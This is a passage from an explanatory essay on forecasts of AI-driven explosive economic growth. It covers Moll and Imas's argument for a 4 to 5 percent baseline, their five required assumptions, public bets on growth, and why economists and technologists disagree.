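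In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argue that the higher growth forecasts are very unlikely to come true in the next 10 to 15 years. Imas is also director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. Both believe AI's abilities are already growing explosively, but consider economic growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a much more reasonable baseline.

They recommend thinking about how rich a country will be before choosing a growth rate. The table shows what several forecasts would mean if the growth lasted 15 years:

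| Growth per year | Who mentions it | Output after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | the American trend | 1.3 times |
| 4.7% | within Moll and Imas's baseline | 2 times |
| 10–15% | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 4 to 8 times |
| 30% | Leopold Aschenbrenner, in an essay on AI | 51 times |
| 100% | Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher | 33,000 times |

A country growing at less than 5 percent a year can double its income in 15 years, which most people would call a great success. Working out the total that a growth rate implies is a good way to catch careless forecasts, but a surprising total is not evidence that growth will be slower. At its average pace after 1978, China's income per person more than tripled in 15 years.

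Moll and Imas agree that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion. They argue that five assumptions would all have to hold in practice:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

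The assumption about spending is the bottleneck argument stated in terms of what customers pay for. In the 80 percent example, if automated tasks become ten times as productive and displaced workers do not move to other tasks, the automated tasks' share of spending falls from 80 to 29 percent. Further gains in those tasks then add much less to national growth. The rest of the money goes to things AI cannot supply cheaply, such as land, scarce materials and work that people want a human to do.

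Imas calls the last of these the "relational sector". In the podcast interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, the host Dwarkesh Patel doubted that such services could be a big part of an economy in which machines built factories and did research. Erdil and Besiroglu also expect people to prefer some human-made goods, such as art, but not to care who made their phones or cars. The answer may depend on prices, because if machine-made goods became very cheap, human services could account for most spending even if people had only a small taste for them.

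The cyberattack assumption resembles Jones's warning that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner. AI has to improve most tasks before output can rise greatly, but an attacker could stop much of the economy by using AI to damage a single essential system, such as a payment network.

Moll and Imas's points about spending and the speed of automation are well supported, but explosive growth might not need all five assumptions. The cheap AI workers described earlier would make an economy grow 20 percent a year without any new technology. The assumptions also aren't independent. An AI system that could automate most research could probably automate much other work, so multiplying five separate probabilities would underestimate the chance of explosive growth.

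Even in their baseline, growth rises from 2 to 4.5 percent a year. That increase would be at least two and a half times as large, in percentage points, as the increase in Britain's growth during the Industrial Revolution.

#### The bet

In August 2026, Moll and Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill and two others on American growth. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if output per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. A rebound from a recession would therefore not count, nor would adding AI systems to the official population.

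MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll's side. At those odds, MacAskill's side can expect to profit if the chance of explosive growth is above 20 percent, and Moll's side can if it is below. Members of MacAskill's side therefore need not think explosive growth is likely to take the bet. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll.

The bet tests a narrower claim than the essay makes. Moll would win if growth reached 12 percent in 2032, although that would contradict the essay's claim about growth above 10 percent. He would also win if growth exploded in 2035. An earlier bet by the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, allowed more time. Barnett wins if, in any year before 2043, world output or energy use rises more than 30 percent above its previous yearly peak.

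### What the two sides disagree about

Some of the disagreement is about which past cases AI resembles. In Asterisk's 2023 debate, Besiroglu argued that growth sped up greatly after both the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that poorer countries have often grown more than 10 percent a year while catching up. He therefore thinks another acceleration would fit the historical record. Jones starts from 150 years of steady American growth, which is compatible with Besiroglu's facts.

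History also bears on whether governments could stop AI from spreading. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that Britain banned the export of some machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but its technology still spread. This is decent evidence that a country cannot keep a profitable technology to itself. It is weaker evidence about rules inside a country, such as a requirement that a human doctor sign every prescription.

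Other disagreements are about what AI will be able to do, and when. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) praises Jones for taking powerful AI seriously but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner. More evidence about the eighteenth century would not settle when automation will come, whether robots can rewire an old building, how much computing an AI worker needs, or whether AI can choose good research questions as well as answer them.

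Argument has done little to bring the two sides together. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 skilled forecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. After reading the other side's arguments, the typical forecaster moved from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, while the typical AI expert stayed at 25 percent. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to state their opponents' case, and they did not converge either.

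The essay's explanation is that the arguments are weak, so people reasonably fall back on the beliefs they started with. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, can produce either ordinary or explosive growth, depending on its settings. Evidence about AI's abilities will arrive before its effect on growth is clear. In Anthropic's model, most of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027.
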